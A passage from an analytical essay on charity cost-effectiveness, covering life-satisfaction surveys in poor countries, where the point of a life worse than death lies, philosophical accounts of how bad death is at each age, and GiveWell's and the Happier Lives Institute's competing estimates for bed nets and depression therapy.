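
This conversion is crude, and it counts every lost year in full, which is wrong on some accounts of why death is bad. But as a rough test, the programme looks good if a typical year is at least half a point above neutral.

### How people in poor countries rate their lives

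The largest source of ratings is the Gallup World Poll, which interviews about 1,000 people a year in most countries. Interviewers ask people to picture a ladder, with the best possible life for them at 10 and the worst possible at 0, and to say where they stand. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, gives average ratings for 2023 to 2025.

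| Country | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Mozambique | 5.34 |
| Niger | 4.94 |
| Nigeria | 4.79 |
| Kenya | 4.67 |
| Ghana | 4.55 |
| Burkina Faso | 4.46 |
| Togo | 4.28 |
| DR Congo | 3.76 |
| Malawi | 3.28 |
| Sierra Leone | 3.25 |

People in Finland rate their lives highest of the 147 countries, at 7.76, and people in Afghanistan lowest, at 1.45, far below any country in Africa. Income explains only part of these differences. Niger is much poorer than Kenya, but its people rate their lives slightly higher.

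Gallup doesn't interview anyone under fifteen, so these figures leave out the next fourteen years of a saved one-year-old's life. They are also national averages, but seasonal malaria medicine goes mostly to Nigeria's rural north, which is poorer than the south.

IDinsight's sample is closer to the people such programmes reach, and it gives a much lower figure. IDinsight picked areas with high poverty and child mortality, then chose the poorer households within them. Average consumption was $329 per person per year. The sample's poor respondents, about 1,800 people, gave an average score of 2.8, and the Kenyans among them averaged 2.3. Better-off households in the same areas averaged 4.3.

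Poverty can't explain the whole gap between 2.8 and the national averages. If each doubling of consumption adds 0.4 points, a gap that large would require the average Ghanaian or Kenyan to consume more than twenty times as much as IDinsight's respondents did. IDinsight also found the scores surprisingly low compared with other studies.

Some of the difference may come from how people understood the ladder. When IDinsight asked what the steps meant, respondents talked mostly about money and possessions, and much less about health. A Kenyan woman whom IDinsight calls Tabitha put people with no bed, chairs, cows or goats at 0, and put herself there too. A poor person who treats the ladder as a measure of wealth will give a low answer even if much of her day is pleasant. Some respondents may also have hoped that a low answer would bring help.

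For the children in the example, an average between 3 and 4.5 seems a fair guess, though nobody has measured it.

### Where the neutral point lies

In its 2019 interviews, IDinsight also asked whether any step on the ladder was worse than death. About a third of respondents said no life could be worse than death, often because they believed nothing could cancel the value of life. The others chose a step, which averaged 0.56. They rated their own lives at 2.21 on average, about 1.65 points above the level they considered neutral.

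If the third of respondents who named no step are counted as zeros, the average falls to 0.37. This reasonably takes their answer at face value, but it may misread them, because someone can refuse on principle to call any life worse than death without having a view on how such a life would feel.

The sample was small (70 people according to the Happier Lives Institute, 47 interviews in all according to IDinsight's companion volume), but it was drawn from people who know extreme poverty first-hand. A Ghanaian farmer, called James in IDinsight's account, was on step 2 and considered 0 worse than death. For him, 0 meant having no family and nobody to rely on. Hamisi, a Kenyan labourer on step 1, also chose 0. He described it as finding no work for two days and so having no money for food. He and his family had gone to bed hungry four times in the previous month.

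Tabitha rejected the question. She thought that a life at step 9 or 10 could be worse than death, and gave the example of a rich man's wife made wretched by his affairs. If she is right, the ladder has no single neutral point, because it doesn't measure some of what makes a life bad.

People's guesses about the ladder can also be far off. Hamisi expected a grant of $1,000, about a year's earnings, to lift his family from step 1 to step 7. Comparisons between households suggest a gain of well under one step. People who are asked at which step life becomes worse than death must similarly imagine a state that most of them have never been in.

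Surveys elsewhere have found somewhat higher neutral points. In an unpublished British survey of 75 people by Peasgood and co-authors, respondents preferred death to life at about 2. Jamison and Shukla surveyed 600 people in the United States, Brazil and China, and the preliminary average was 25 on a scale from 0 to 100. That converts directly to 2.5 out of 10, but their scale differs from the usual one, and private correspondence about the study suggests that 1.8 is a better equivalent. A later pilot by the Happier Lives Institute found a neutral point of 1.3.

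Some researchers put the neutral point at 5 instead. Diener and co-authors (2018) appear to treat the middle of the scale as neutral, though they may have meant only that it is halfway between the ends. A serious argument for 5 is that if a person is more dissatisfied than satisfied, and satisfaction is what makes life go well, then their wellbeing is negative and more years should be bad for them.

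The Happier Lives Institute's pilot tested this by asking two separate questions. Respondents put the point where someone is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5, but the point where life stops being worth living at 1.3. So they thought a dissatisfied person could still have a life worth living. They may value things that satisfaction leaves out, such as enjoyment. They may also have imagined a bad period instead of a whole life, or thought it wrong to say a life isn't worth living unless it is among the most miserable. Or they may have considered the effects of their existence on others, although the Institute had told them not to.

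With a neutral point of 5, the average person in 46 of Gallup's 147 countries, including Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana, would be living a life that is bad for them. With a neutral point of 2 or even 3, this would be true only of Afghanistan. Many people reject 5 for that reason alone, relying on intuition, but it can also be tested against behaviour. If 5 were right, and people acted on it, a large share of patients in these countries would turn down treatment that could save their lives, but clinics don't see this.

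One small survey points the other way. *Sign of quality of life in GiveWell's analyses*, a post on an effective altruism forum, describes interviews with thirty people in a Kenyan slum. Each marked their own life and death on a line from the worst imaginable situation to the best. With death set at 0 and the ends at −1 and 1, respondents' lives averaged −0.18. The median respondent said they wanted to live two more years.

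This method has the advantage of asking people to place death on the scale directly. With a standard deviation of 0.40, chance alone is also unlikely to explain an average so far below zero. But the post concedes that the questions may have been leading. For example, they told respondents to write "0" next to death, which could suggest that lives belong on both sides of it. The survey also covered only thirty people in one slum, so its results justify running a better survey but little else.

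### What a year of poverty is worth

A much larger study, *For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2025), surveyed nearly 20,000 people in seven countries, including over 2,000 in Nigeria, without asking any of them to name a neutral point. Respondents imagined that they had a painless but fatal disease. A drug would let them live longer but cost so much that they would spend the rest of their lives in poverty.

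Suppose someone has ten years left without the drug and would get twenty more with it. If they take it, they prefer thirty years in poverty to ten at their present standard of living. Leaving aside any preference for having good things sooner, a year in poverty must then be worth at least a third as much to them as a normal year. By varying the numbers, the researchers estimate θ, the share of a year's value that a person loses by becoming poor:

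θ = (value of a non-poor year − value of a poor year) ÷ (value of a non-poor year − value of being dead)

θ is the share of a year's value that a person loses by living in poverty. At 0 they lose nothing, and at 1 a year in poverty is worth no more than being dead. Decerf and colleagues put θ between 0.5 and 1, with 0.75 as their main estimate. At 0.75, a year in poverty is worth a quarter as much as a year out of poverty, and losing a year of life is as bad as spending 1.33 years in poverty.

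The ladder allows a rough comparison between this and the other surveys. IDinsight's poor households averaged 2.8 on it, and its better-off households averaged 4.3. For poverty to remove three quarters of a year's value, the neutral point would have to be 2.3, only half a point below the poor households' average. It would have to be 1.3 for poverty to remove half the value (θ = 0.5), and 2.8 for poverty to remove all of it (θ = 1). All three neutral points are higher than the one that poor Ghanaians and Kenyans themselves gave.

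That comparison may be unreliable. The households that IDinsight calls wealthy are wealthy only by local standards. The people in the newer study were internet users, much better educated than others in their countries, and most were imagining a fall into poverty. Losing a comfortable life is painful in itself, and people who have never been poor may underestimate how much they would get used to poverty. But the results changed little when the researchers showed respondents pictures of life in poverty, and they were similar in rural and urban areas and across income groups.

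The design can't show whether a poor person's life is worse than death, because the researchers assume that it never is. They accept that some destitute people might seem better off dead, but argue that no policy could proceed on that basis. The study therefore supports a low value for years in poverty, but it is the researchers' assumption, not anyone's answers, that keeps this value from falling below zero. Decerf and colleagues say GiveWell is using their design in ongoing work.

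The lowest positive figure in the table at the start, 0.2 for a year rated 2.2 with a neutral point of 2, mixes groups in a similar way. The rating comes from poor Africans and the neutral point from Britons, and the two groups may use the ladder quite differently. Someone who puts a mud house with no furniture at 0, for example, has no lower score to give torture. It therefore makes more sense to subtract a group's neutral point from its own ratings. Only IDinsight's interviews allow this for people in extreme poverty, and they give about 1.65, well over the half point that the programme needs.

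### Evidence from moods and choices

If a life is good to the extent that it feels good, how people feel from moment to moment matters more than how they judge their lives as a whole. Gallup asks people whether they laughed, enjoyed themselves or learned something interesting the day before, and whether they felt worry, sadness or anger. Helliwell and colleagues find that the positive emotions are more than twice as common as the negative ones worldwide, and that emotions differ less between countries than ladder ratings do. So daily life in poor countries may feel closer to daily life in rich ones than the three-point gap in those ratings suggests.

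Asking people how they felt yesterday leaves less room for comparison with richer neighbours than asking them to place their lives on a ladder. Adaptation, the tendency to get used to circumstances, still affects the answers, but its effect is easier to interpret. If a poor person has adapted so well that she enjoys most of her days, those days feel good to her. But counting emotions ignores how strong they are. A day with some laughter and several hours of severe pain could score well on these six emotions, which include neither physical pain nor hunger. The global ratio is also weak evidence about the very poorest, and IDinsight's survey covered only life satisfaction, so there is no measure of mood to compare with its figure of 2.8.

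Researchers can better estimate how good people's experiences are by contacting them at random times and asking whether they would skip the present moment if they would miss nothing that mattered later. The answers take account of how intense the experience is, and people don't have to rate it on a scale. But someone might skip most of an ordinary working day and still have a good life because of the hours they would keep, so the share of time people would skip doesn't show whether their lives are good overall. People may also want to skip a dull hour only because something better is coming, a reason that doesn't apply to skipping a whole life.

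The amount people would pay to avoid dying is evidence about their preferences. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results of IDinsight's 2019 questions about paying for a lower risk of death. Interviewers first used pictures to teach respondents about small probabilities, and let them spread the payments over ten years. Scaled up to the prevention of one death and adjusted for local prices, the answers came to between $66,795 and $90,453.

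IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences*, a summary of the same survey, gives a central value of $40,721 for averting the death of someone aged five or over, about 124 times a respondent's yearly consumption. The exact sum matters for comparing lives with income, but even a small payment would show that people want to go on living. Poor people who give up food or school fees to reduce their risk of death evidently don't regard their lives as a burden.

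People may be willing to pay for other reasons, however. They fear death, and probably would even if their lives held more suffering than happiness. Many also have dependants. In one Ghanaian family that IDinsight interviewed, a man's younger sons left school after he died and his eldest stopped his paid ploughing for a year. A father might pay a great deal to spare his family that, whatever he thought of his own life. The payments were also hypothetical. For children, the evidence is even less direct, because it shows only what parents would pay.

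IDinsight noticed that its two kinds of evidence conflict. Respondents' ladder scores depend heavily on consumption, but when making choices they put much more weight on survival. This could be because people care about staying alive for reasons that life satisfaction does not capture, or because they overrate survival out of fear. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

One could simply ask people whether they are glad to be alive. Their answers would directly give the judgement that researchers try to infer from a scale by using a neutral point. Some of the same doubts apply, however. People may feel that they ought to say yes, especially to a stranger, and those who have died cannot be asked.

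The hardest case for this approach is people who have tried to end their lives. In January 2021 GiveWell recommended a grant of about $7 million to the Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention, which supports bans on the pesticides most often used in suicide, and expected it to save 25,938 lives. *Sign of quality of life in GiveWell's analyses* suggests that these people may value their lives negatively, and that saving them might therefore not be a benefit.

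Evidence on people who survive suicide attempts gives good reason not to treat a wish to die at one moment as a judgment on all the years that follow. A commenter on the post cites figures showing that about 70% of survivors never make another attempt and about 10% later die by suicide. In a small French study of people who had attempted suicide as adolescents, more than three quarters said ten years later that they were happy in their personal lives. The researchers could trace only two thirds of the group, and only two thirds of those replied, so the result may overstate how happy the whole group was.

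### Whether outsiders should judge such lives

Some people object to researchers making this judgment for others. A researcher's choice in Oxford or California to set the neutral point at 5 implies that tens of millions of Nigerians lead lives that are bad for them, without anyone having asked them. In notes sent to GiveWell, IDinsight (2019) quotes its own Dan Stein, who did not consider San Franciscans, himself included, "viable arbiters of the trade-off between life and money for poor africans" and wanted to know what recipients thought.

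The usual reply is that funders can't avoid the judgement. IDinsight argues that anyone who divides a limited budget between programmes already assigns values to lives and incomes, even if they never write them down. If GiveWell assigns 127 units of value to averting a one-year-old's death, it has implicitly decided how good the child's years are compared with more consumption for someone else. A charity that funds only cash transfers has made a different, less visible judgement.

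This reply works for comparisons, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A funder can save lives because people want to live, without judging how well their lives go. On that approach, a person who rates their life at 1 and wants to go on living has as strong a claim to help as anyone else, and no neutral point is needed. Under the subtraction, a programme gets no credit for saving someone at the neutral point and loses credit for saving someone below it, even if both are grateful. It seems wrong to trust a person's answer about life satisfaction completely and ignore their answer about whether they want to live.

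Relying on people's wishes also has limits. A one-year-old has no settled wish to live to seventy, so someone else has to judge on the child's behalf. And knowing that someone wants to live is not enough for a funder to compare one more survivor with fifty families who have more to eat.

The objection is strongest against neutral points that outsiders choose from theory or from their own reaction to poverty. It is much weaker against 0.56, which came from people who live in poverty. Their views currently have only limited influence. GiveWell's age weights are based more on the views of 70 of its donors than on those of people in Ghana or Kenya, even though GiveWell may be, as IDinsight suggests, "among the world's most democratic private philanthropic foundations".

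Dropping the question altogether would mean assuming that no life is bad for the person living it, even a life of constant pain. That assumption is as much an outsider's judgement as any other.

### The people whose lives may be bad

Many people can be below neutral even when the average is above it. Ratings in IDinsight's sample averaged 2.8, with a standard deviation of 2.32. If they followed a bell curve, with the lower tail counted as 0, about 16% of people would answer 0 and another 13% would answer 1. Roughly one person in six would then be below neutral on the day of the interview if the neutral point were 0.5, and nearly three in ten if it were 2.

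These figures overstate the number of people whose whole lives are bad. Some respondents will have misunderstood the ladder or answered during a bad month, and ratings averaged over a lifetime would vary less. But surveys also miss people too ill to be interviewed, which lowers the figures.

A malaria programme cannot choose which children it saves, so someone who simply adds up good and bad years needs to know only the average. Someone who thinks suffering counts for more than happiness also needs to know how many of the lives are bad, and how bad they are. Suppose that 90% of the children have lives 2 points above neutral and 10% have lives 2 points below. The average is 1.6 points a year above neutral. The programme would do harm on balance only if each point below neutral counted more than nine times as much as a point above.

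The 0-to-10 ladder makes it hard for bad lives to count for much. If the neutral point is 0.5, the worst possible year is worth −0.5 and the best is worth 9.5, so it would take 19 of the worst years to cancel out one of the best. The scale may describe most lives accurately, but it can't be right for someone with untreated cancer pain. People who worry most about extreme suffering therefore have reason not to rely on ladder scores at all.

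### How lives change over sixty-five years

The ratings describe adults today, but a child saved now will spend most of their life in the second half of the century. Poor people often expect their lives to improve. James thought he would rise from 2 to 7 within five years if the rains were good. Tabitha, who has liver cirrhosis and sometimes goes two weeks without her medicine, expected to go from 0 to 5. Hamisi expected to move only from 1 to 2.

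Actual changes have been slower. Helliwell and colleagues find significant gains in 79 countries since 2006–2010 and significant losses in 41. Only 21 countries gained a full point, most of them in Central and Eastern Europe. Eight lost more than a point, and most of those are in or near major conflict zones. A similar loss is a real risk for children in Borno, where an insurgency began in 2009.

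Growth could make a modest difference. If consumption rises by 2.3% a year, it doubles twice in sixty years. At 0.4 points per doubling, a person who starts at 2.2 reaches 3.0 and averages about 2.6 over the period. Even with a neutral point of 2, the average year is then worth 0.6 points instead of 0.2, which is enough to put the programme above GiveWell's bar.

That calculation relies on a comparison between richer and poorer households at one time. Research by Stevenson and Wolfers on lower-income countries suggests about 0.25 points per doubling of income, and the effect would be smaller still if richer people rate their lives highly mainly because their neighbours have less. Health matters too, but IDinsight's respondents with a health condition were only 0.3 points lower on the ladder. The neutral point may also rise as people get richer and expect more from life, which would remove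 some of the apparent gain from growth. The British figure of 2, compared with 0.56 in Ghana and Kenya, may be a sign of this.

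## Choosing how much a death counts at each age

Even if the hundred children's 6,500 extra years are good ones, an evaluator still has to decide how bad it would have been for them to die at age one. A one-year-old has more life to lose than an adult, but is barely aware of having a future. Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to each cause worldwide, treated the death of a ten-year-old as the worst in versions up to 2010. In later versions they treated an infant's death as worse than that, and gave stillbirths no weight.

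Philosophers have three main accounts of whether and why death is bad. Plant, McGuire and Dupret turned each into a formula to see how much the choice among them matters to donors.

### Three formulas

Deprivationism is the view that death is bad for a person by as much as the good life it takes away. Two of its leading defenders are the philosophers John Broome and Ben Bradley. The calculation is:

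loss = wellbeing above neutral × years lost

On the time-relative interest account, the harm also depends on how strongly the person is psychologically connected to their future. Jeff McMahan set out this view in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), drawing on Derek Parfit's argument that what matters in survival is a connection between minds and not the persistence of a body. A baby has few of the memories, preferences and character traits of the adult it would become, so it has a weaker stake in that adult's life:

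loss = wellbeing above neutral × years lost × strength of connection

Epicureans hold that death is not bad for the person who dies, so for them the loss is always zero.

Plant and colleagues estimate the connection in the middle formula with a straight line that rises from zero at six months after conception to full strength at age 5, 15 or 25. If A is the age of full connection, someone of a younger age a has a connection of (a + 0.25) ÷ (A + 0.25), where 0.25 years is the three months before birth.

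The table applies the formulas to three people who would each live to 70, with every year two points above neutral. The losses are in WELLBYs.

| Account | Newborn | Five-year-old | Forty-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprivationism | 140 | 130 | 60 |
| Time-relative interest, full connection at 5 | 7 | 130 | 60 |
| Time-relative interest, full connection at 15 | 2 | 45 | 60 |
| Time-relative interest, full connection at 25 | 1 | 27 | 60 |
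| Epicureanism | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deprivationists and supporters of the time-relative interest account agree about how bad death is for the forty-year-old. They disagree only about the young, who are most of the people a malaria programme saves. With these straight lines, the time-relative interest account implies that the worst age to die is when a person's psychological connection to their future self becomes complete.

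### Whether the dead can lose anything

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death isn't bad for the person who dies, because nothing can be bad for someone who doesn't exist. His argument allows that dying may hurt and that a death may devastate a family. It is harder to answer than it looks, because there seems to be no time at which death makes the person worse off. Someone who breaks a leg is worse off at a particular time, but before death the person is still alive, and afterwards there is nobody to be worse off. People also don't regard the centuries before their birth as a misfortune, although they didn't exist then either.

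Deprivationists can reply that a victim need not feel a loss. If a woman's friends betray her and she never finds out, her life still seems to have gone worse than she thought. Death is bad in a similar way, because a life that ends at age one contains less good than it would have if it had lasted to seventy. This comparison doesn't require the dead child to suffer at any moment.

An early death deprives a person of years in a way that a late birth does not, which answers the comparison with the time before birth. A child who dies at one could have lived for decades longer, but a child born decades earlier would almost certainly have been somebody else, with different parents.

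These replies seem good enough to justify counting death as a loss, though they don't explain when the loss happens. Deprivationists may have to accept that some things are bad for a person without being bad at any particular time.

Epicureans have more trouble explaining why killing is so wrong. If death does no harm to the person who dies, someone who painlessly kills a sleeping hermit has harmed nobody. Epicureans can still call the killing wrong, because the hermit wanted to live and never agreed to die. But killing him is far worse than most other things one could do to him without his consent, and the obvious reason is that he lost so much.

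Plant and colleagues note that the strict view has few supporters. A weaker version, on which death can be bad but living well matters more than living long, may be more popular. They calculate results only for the strict version, so a weak Epicurean should expect a value somewhere between zero and the values the other two accounts give.

### Whether a newborn loses the most

If deprivationists measure the loss from a death only by the years the person misses, an earlier death is always a greater loss, and they have to say when the counting starts. If it starts at birth, a baby delivered at 35 weeks who dies loses a whole lifetime, but a 36-week foetus that dies in the womb loses nothing. If it starts at conception, an embryo one minute old loses more by dying than a twenty-year-old does, which hardly anyone believes.

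Deprivationists can say that people care less about very early deaths because fewer people knew the child, and that this reflects other people's grief, not the child's loss. That is a fair point about newborns, but it is less convincing about embryos, since most people don't think of an embryo as the victim of a tragedy even when they consider only the embryo.

The time-relative interest account avoids the sharp line because, on this account, the harm of death grows gradually. It also fits the common beliefs that a late abortion is more serious than an early one, and that a mother's interests outweigh those of a foetus.

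But the account's results for infants can be just as odd. If people become fully connected to their futures at 15, a newborn's seventy years count for about as much as fourteen months of an adult's life. A doctor who could save only one patient should then save a 68-year-old with two years to live rather than a healthy newborn. The account doesn't require connection to grow at any particular rate, so one could avoid this result by having it rise steeply in the first months. But the steeper the rise, the closer the results come to those of deprivationism.

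The full weight given to adults is also doubtful. Memories fade and characters change, so a twenty-year-old is probably not fully connected to the person they will be at seventy. If adults' connections are weaker than the formula assumes, the gap in weight between adults and children shrinks.

Injuries before birth raise a different problem. If a pregnant woman takes a drug that treats her illness but causes severe birth defects, as thalidomide did, the account seems to imply that she does little wrong, because a foetus has almost no connection to its future. In a comment on the report by Plant and colleagues, the philosopher Richard Chappell objects that this misreads McMahan, who counts all the interests an act affects, "present or future". The injured child will grow up to have strong interests that the injury damages, whereas a foetus that dies never develops those interests.

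Plant, following the philosopher Hilary Greaves, replies that one then has to say which future interests count. Suppose only the interests the child will actually have count. If a donor saves a baby, it grows up with a strong interest in having lived, so saving it was good. If the donor does nothing, that interest never exists, so nothing bad has happened. The donor therefore can't use this view to decide whether to save the baby.

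Plant's own formula counts only the interests a person has at the time of death. It makes clear whom to save, but it leaves the verdict on the drug unchanged. Supporters could use one rule for deaths and another for injuries, but they would need a reason for the difference other than getting the answers they want.

### What the accounts imply for the hundred children

GiveWell didn't derive its age weights from any of these theories, but its value of 2.3 units for a year of healthy life lost to disability allows a comparison. To get this figure, GiveWell divided its weight for a death at each age by the years of life remaining, then averaged the results for ages ten and over. It left out younger children because their weights are low relative to the years they have left.

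At 2.3 units per year of life, preventing the death of a baby with 65 years ahead would be worth about 150 units under deprivationism. GiveWell assigns 127 units (85% of that) for a one-year-old and 84 (56%) for a newborn. It therefore discounts infant deaths, in line with the time-relative interest account, but far less than the straight-line versions of that account, which give a one-year-old between 5% and 24% of the full value.

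GiveWell's weights also fall more slowly with age than the number of years a person has left. Under deprivationism, a five-year-old's death is 2.2 times as bad as a forty-year-old's if both would otherwise have lived to 70, compared with 1.6 times as bad under GiveWell's weights. Some of the donors and staff whose views shaped the weights may have been thinking of the children and parents who depend on a forty-year-old. None of the three formulas includes the effect on these dependents.

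The curve resembles deprivationism with a moderate discount for infants and some extra weight for adults. The next table shows how the 12,700 units for the hundred one-year-olds would change if GiveWell strictly followed a single account and valued each full year at 2.3 units. The last column shows the average wellbeing the children would need for their own gain to reach GiveWell's funding bar, based on the earlier rough conversion of 0.4 WELLBYs per unit.

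| Account | Share of each year that counts | Units for the hundred children | Points above neutral needed to reach the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprivationism | 100% | 14,950 | 0.4 |
| Time-relative interest, full connection at 5 | 24% | 3,560 | 1.9 |
| Time-relative interest, full connection at 15 | 8% | 1,230 | 5.4 |
| Time-relative interest, full connection at 25 | 5% | 740 | 9.0 |
| Epicureanism | 0% | 0 | Cannot reach it |

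The programme exceeds the bar of 7,200 units only under deprivationism. If the connection becomes complete at age 15, the children's gain is worth about as much as the cash benchmark of 1,200 units.

The last column allows for the possibility that a good year is worth more than 2.3 units. Poor Ghanaians and Kenyans rated their own lives about 1.65 points above neutral, which would put the programme just below the bar if connection is complete at age 5. If connection is complete only at 15 or 25, no choice of neutral point would bring the programme up to the bar, because people who rate their lives at 4.5 can't be 5.4 points above neutral on a ladder that starts at 0.

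### Bed nets against therapy

Plant and colleagues compared three charities more fully. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) pays for bed nets, StrongMinds treats women with depression through group talk therapy in Uganda and Zambia, and GiveDirectly gives out cash. The therapy and the cash mainly improve lives, so their results don't depend on how much a death counts.

They assume that AMF averts one death for every $3,000, a figure from GiveWell. The average person who dies of malaria in their data is 20, but 58% of the dead are under five, with an average age of 1.5, and the rest have an average age of 46. They also assume that anyone saved would live to 70, so the average gain is 50 years.

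They use 4.95 for life satisfaction over those years. The average in the countries where AMF works is 4.5, but they guess that the people who receive nets are nearer 4. They then add about a point, assuming that ratings in those countries will keep rising by 0.04 a year, the rate between 2004 and 2020.

With deprivationism and a neutral point of 0, each death averted is worth 4.95 × 50, or about 247 WELLBYs. That comes to 83 WELLBYs per $1,000. Adding the grief spared and higher later incomes brings the total to 90.

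The results below, in WELLBYs per $1,000, come from the report's text and from the summary chart as Plant and colleagues describe it.

| Charity and account | Neutral point 0 | Neutral point 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AMF, deprivationism | 90 | About 6 |
| AMF, time-relative interest, full connection at 5 | 56 | About 6 |
| AMF, time-relative interest, full connection at 25 | 41 | About 6 |
| AMF, Epicureanism | About 6 | About 6 |
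| StrongMinds | 77 | 77 |
| GiveDirectly | 8 to 9 | 8 to 9 |

AMF beats StrongMinds only on deprivationism with a neutral point below 1, and then by at most 30%. Under the assumptions least favourable to AMF, StrongMinds is about twelve times better. Even AMF's lead depends on the assumed rise in life satisfaction. If life satisfaction stayed at 4, AMF would produce at most about 73 WELLBYs, and StrongMinds would be better on every account.

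The two middle figures for AMF may be too high. They are close to the result of assuming that everyone loses fifty years and then discounting the 58% of deaths that occur before age five. But a child who dies at 1.5 loses more than 68 years and an adult who dies at 46 loses 24, so children account for most of the years lost. Treating the two groups separately gives roughly 45 and 28 instead of 56 and 41. Plant and colleagues say that simulating the full spread of ages didn't change their results significantly, which is hard to reconcile with these lower figures.

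### GiveWell's reply and the later revisions

In March 2023 GiveWell published its own estimates of 17 WELLBYs per $1,000 for StrongMinds and 70 for AMF. It used deprivationism with a neutral point of 0.5, which it considered closest to its existing moral weights. But most of its disagreement with the Happier Lives Institute was about therapy. The institute had estimated that each treatment produced 13 WELLBYs, including benefits to the rest of the household, and GiveWell estimated 1.8.

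GiveWell reduced the effect because patients may tell interviewers what they want to hear, because journals favour studies with good results, and because programmes often work less well outside trials. Its biggest change was to the estimated benefits for relatives. The institute had assumed that each household member gains 53% as much as the patient, based on three studies of families in which a child was ill or had been in a car accident. GiveWell guessed 15%. It admitted that many of these adjustments were subjective, and gave a range of 3 to 57 WELLBYs per $1,000.

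GiveWell also thought the original figures were implausible. They implied that treating 19 people for depression does as much good as preventing the death of a child under five, and that one course of therapy does nearly twice as much good as sparing a family the grief of a death.

Happier Lives Institute's *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) complained that GiveWell had adopted the assumptions most favourable to saving lives without pointing out that other reasonable views reverse the ranking. The complaint is only partly fair. GiveWell did name its assumptions, and it didn't use the most favourable neutral point, which would have been 0. But it gave no results for other accounts, so readers couldn't see how far the 70 would fall. On GiveWell's own figure for therapy, StrongMinds would come out ahead only under Epicureanism or with a neutral point above about 4.

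The Happier Lives Institute has since come much closer to GiveWell on how much therapy helps. It first cut its estimate of the benefit to relatives to 38% of the recipient's, after a critic noticed that the parents' depression had got worse in one of the three studies. Later in 2023 it reviewed many more trials, lowered that figure to 16%, and cut its estimate for StrongMinds from 62 WELLBYs per $1,000 to 30. It also made AMF its second top charity, with an estimate of 7 to 90 WELLBYs per $1,000 depending on the philosophical view.

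By November 2024 the estimate for StrongMinds was 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, and Happier Lives Institute (2025) gives the same figure, based on 1.8 WELLBYs per treatment. GiveWell estimated the same benefit per treatment in 2023, but the institute's figure per $1,000 is higher because it puts the cost of a treatment at $45 rather than GiveWell's $105. StrongMinds expects the cost to fall to $20. If it does, and the treatment remains as effective, therapy would produce 90 WELLBYs per $1,000 and match the best case for bed nets.

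With StrongMinds at 40 and AMF as the institute modelled it in 2022, bed nets beat therapy on deprivationism at any neutral point below about 3. On the time-relative interest account, with a neutral point of 0, bed nets are ahead if full connection comes at age 5 and roughly level with therapy if it comes at 25. So the original finding that therapy wins on nearly every view depended more on overestimating therapy than on the philosophy of death.

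The choice of philosophical account matters much more for a programme that saves only young children. If the hundred Nigerian children rate their lives at 4.5, the neutral point is 0.5 and saving them all costs $400,000, the children gain 65 WELLBYs per $1,000 under deprivationism, well above the figure for therapy. Under the time-relative interest account, they gain 15 if full connection to their future selves comes at age 5. If it comes at age 15, they gain only 5, which is less than the figure for cash transfers. AMF's results fall less under this account because 42% of the deaths it averts are at ages five and over, where the discount is small or zero.

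The Happier Lives Institute doesn't say which account is right. Its *2022-23 Annual Review* (2024) admits that the institute doesn't know how to settle the trade-off between living longer and living better. Its current recommendations don't include AMF, and its *Living Review of WELLBY Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2026) leaves out programmes that mainly save lives because of the philosophical complications. A donor who wants to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that improve them is left with a model from 2022.

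### What remains if death harms only the living

An Epicurean can still have reasons to prevent malaria deaths. Ajeya Cotra listed several in GiveWell's *AMF and Population Ethics*, a 2016 reply to an essay by Plant. Families grieve, and they pay for medical care and funerals. If parents have another child after a death, the mother goes through another pregnancy, with its risks, and the family pays to raise the new baby to the age at which the first child died. When an adult dies, the household loses their earnings and care. Epicureans would also count the pain of dying.

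Plant and colleagues put a number on grief. A British study found that losing a child lowers life satisfaction by 0.72 points in the first year. They assume that the effect fades steadily over five years, which halves its average size, and that it applies to all 4.03 other members of the household:

0.72 × 5 × 0.5 × 4.03 = 7.26 WELLBYs per death

For the hundred children, preventing grief alone comes to 726 WELLBYs, about a quarter of the roughly 2,880 needed to meet GiveWell's bar. On the institute's figures, the same $400,000 given through GiveDirectly would produce 3,200.

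Plant and colleagues regard 7.26 as an upper bound, because the family of a child who survives will still grieve when that person eventually dies. But many of the mourners will be different people by then, and losing a seventy-year-old parent is usually easier to bear than losing a toddler. The estimate also leaves out friends and relatives who live elsewhere. The larger uncertainty is whether a British result applies in northern Nigeria.

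Cotra was unsure how long grief lasts. A colleague at GiveWell pointed to studies in which widowed people regained their earlier life satisfaction within a couple of years and their everyday mood within a couple of months, but didn't much trust the studies. Cotra also suggested asking how many years of their own lives parents would give up to save a child, and thought the answer might be several, which would make the loss look much larger. But an Epicurean can't easily use this measure, because they don't think losing years of life is bad for the parent either.

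GiveWell's bed-net model added 9% to the total benefit to cover time spent ill. A commenter on the report by Plant and colleagues noticed that it kept the 9% but applied it separately to each kind of benefit. On the Epicurean view, which gives averted deaths no value, most of the benefit from averted illness therefore disappears too, although people are ill just as often. The commenter estimated that correcting this would nearly double the benefit to the living, excluding grief.

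If illness is also worth 9% of the 12,700 units in the Nigerian example, it adds about 1,140 units, or about 460 WELLBYs. Illness and grief together then add nearly 1,200 WELLBYs, about 40% of the amount needed to meet the bar.

An Epicurean's verdict therefore depends mostly on whether children who avoid malaria earn more as adults. In GiveWell's 2016 model, 27% of AMF's value came from later income, all of which would remain even if averting a death were worth nothing. Plant and colleagues accepted only a quarter of GiveWell's more recent figure, which left 4 WELLBYs per $1,000.

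That may have been too low. In 2025 Giving What We Can applied assumptions from the Happier Lives Institute's newer study of malnutrition treatment to the institute's old model of AMF. According to the institute, this raised the estimated benefits to the living so much that AMF came close to the institute's top charities. If that is right, even Epicureans could rank bed nets alongside therapy. The institute considers it too early to say, because nobody has good direct evidence of how preventing malaria affects wellbeing.

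## Deciding whether births gained or lost should count

The accounts of death in the previous section cover only what the hundred children would lose by dying. If the replacement ratio is about 0.5, saving them also means that about fifty other children are never born. Measuring the ratio more precisely wouldn't settle whether a missing birth is a loss.

An evaluator has to supply another number, the weight given to a life that never starts, as a share of the value of saving an existing child. With r for the replacement ratio and w for that weight:

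value of the programme = deaths averted × 127 × (1 − r × w)

| Weight on a missing birth | Loss from 50 missing births | Value of the programme |
|---|---|---|
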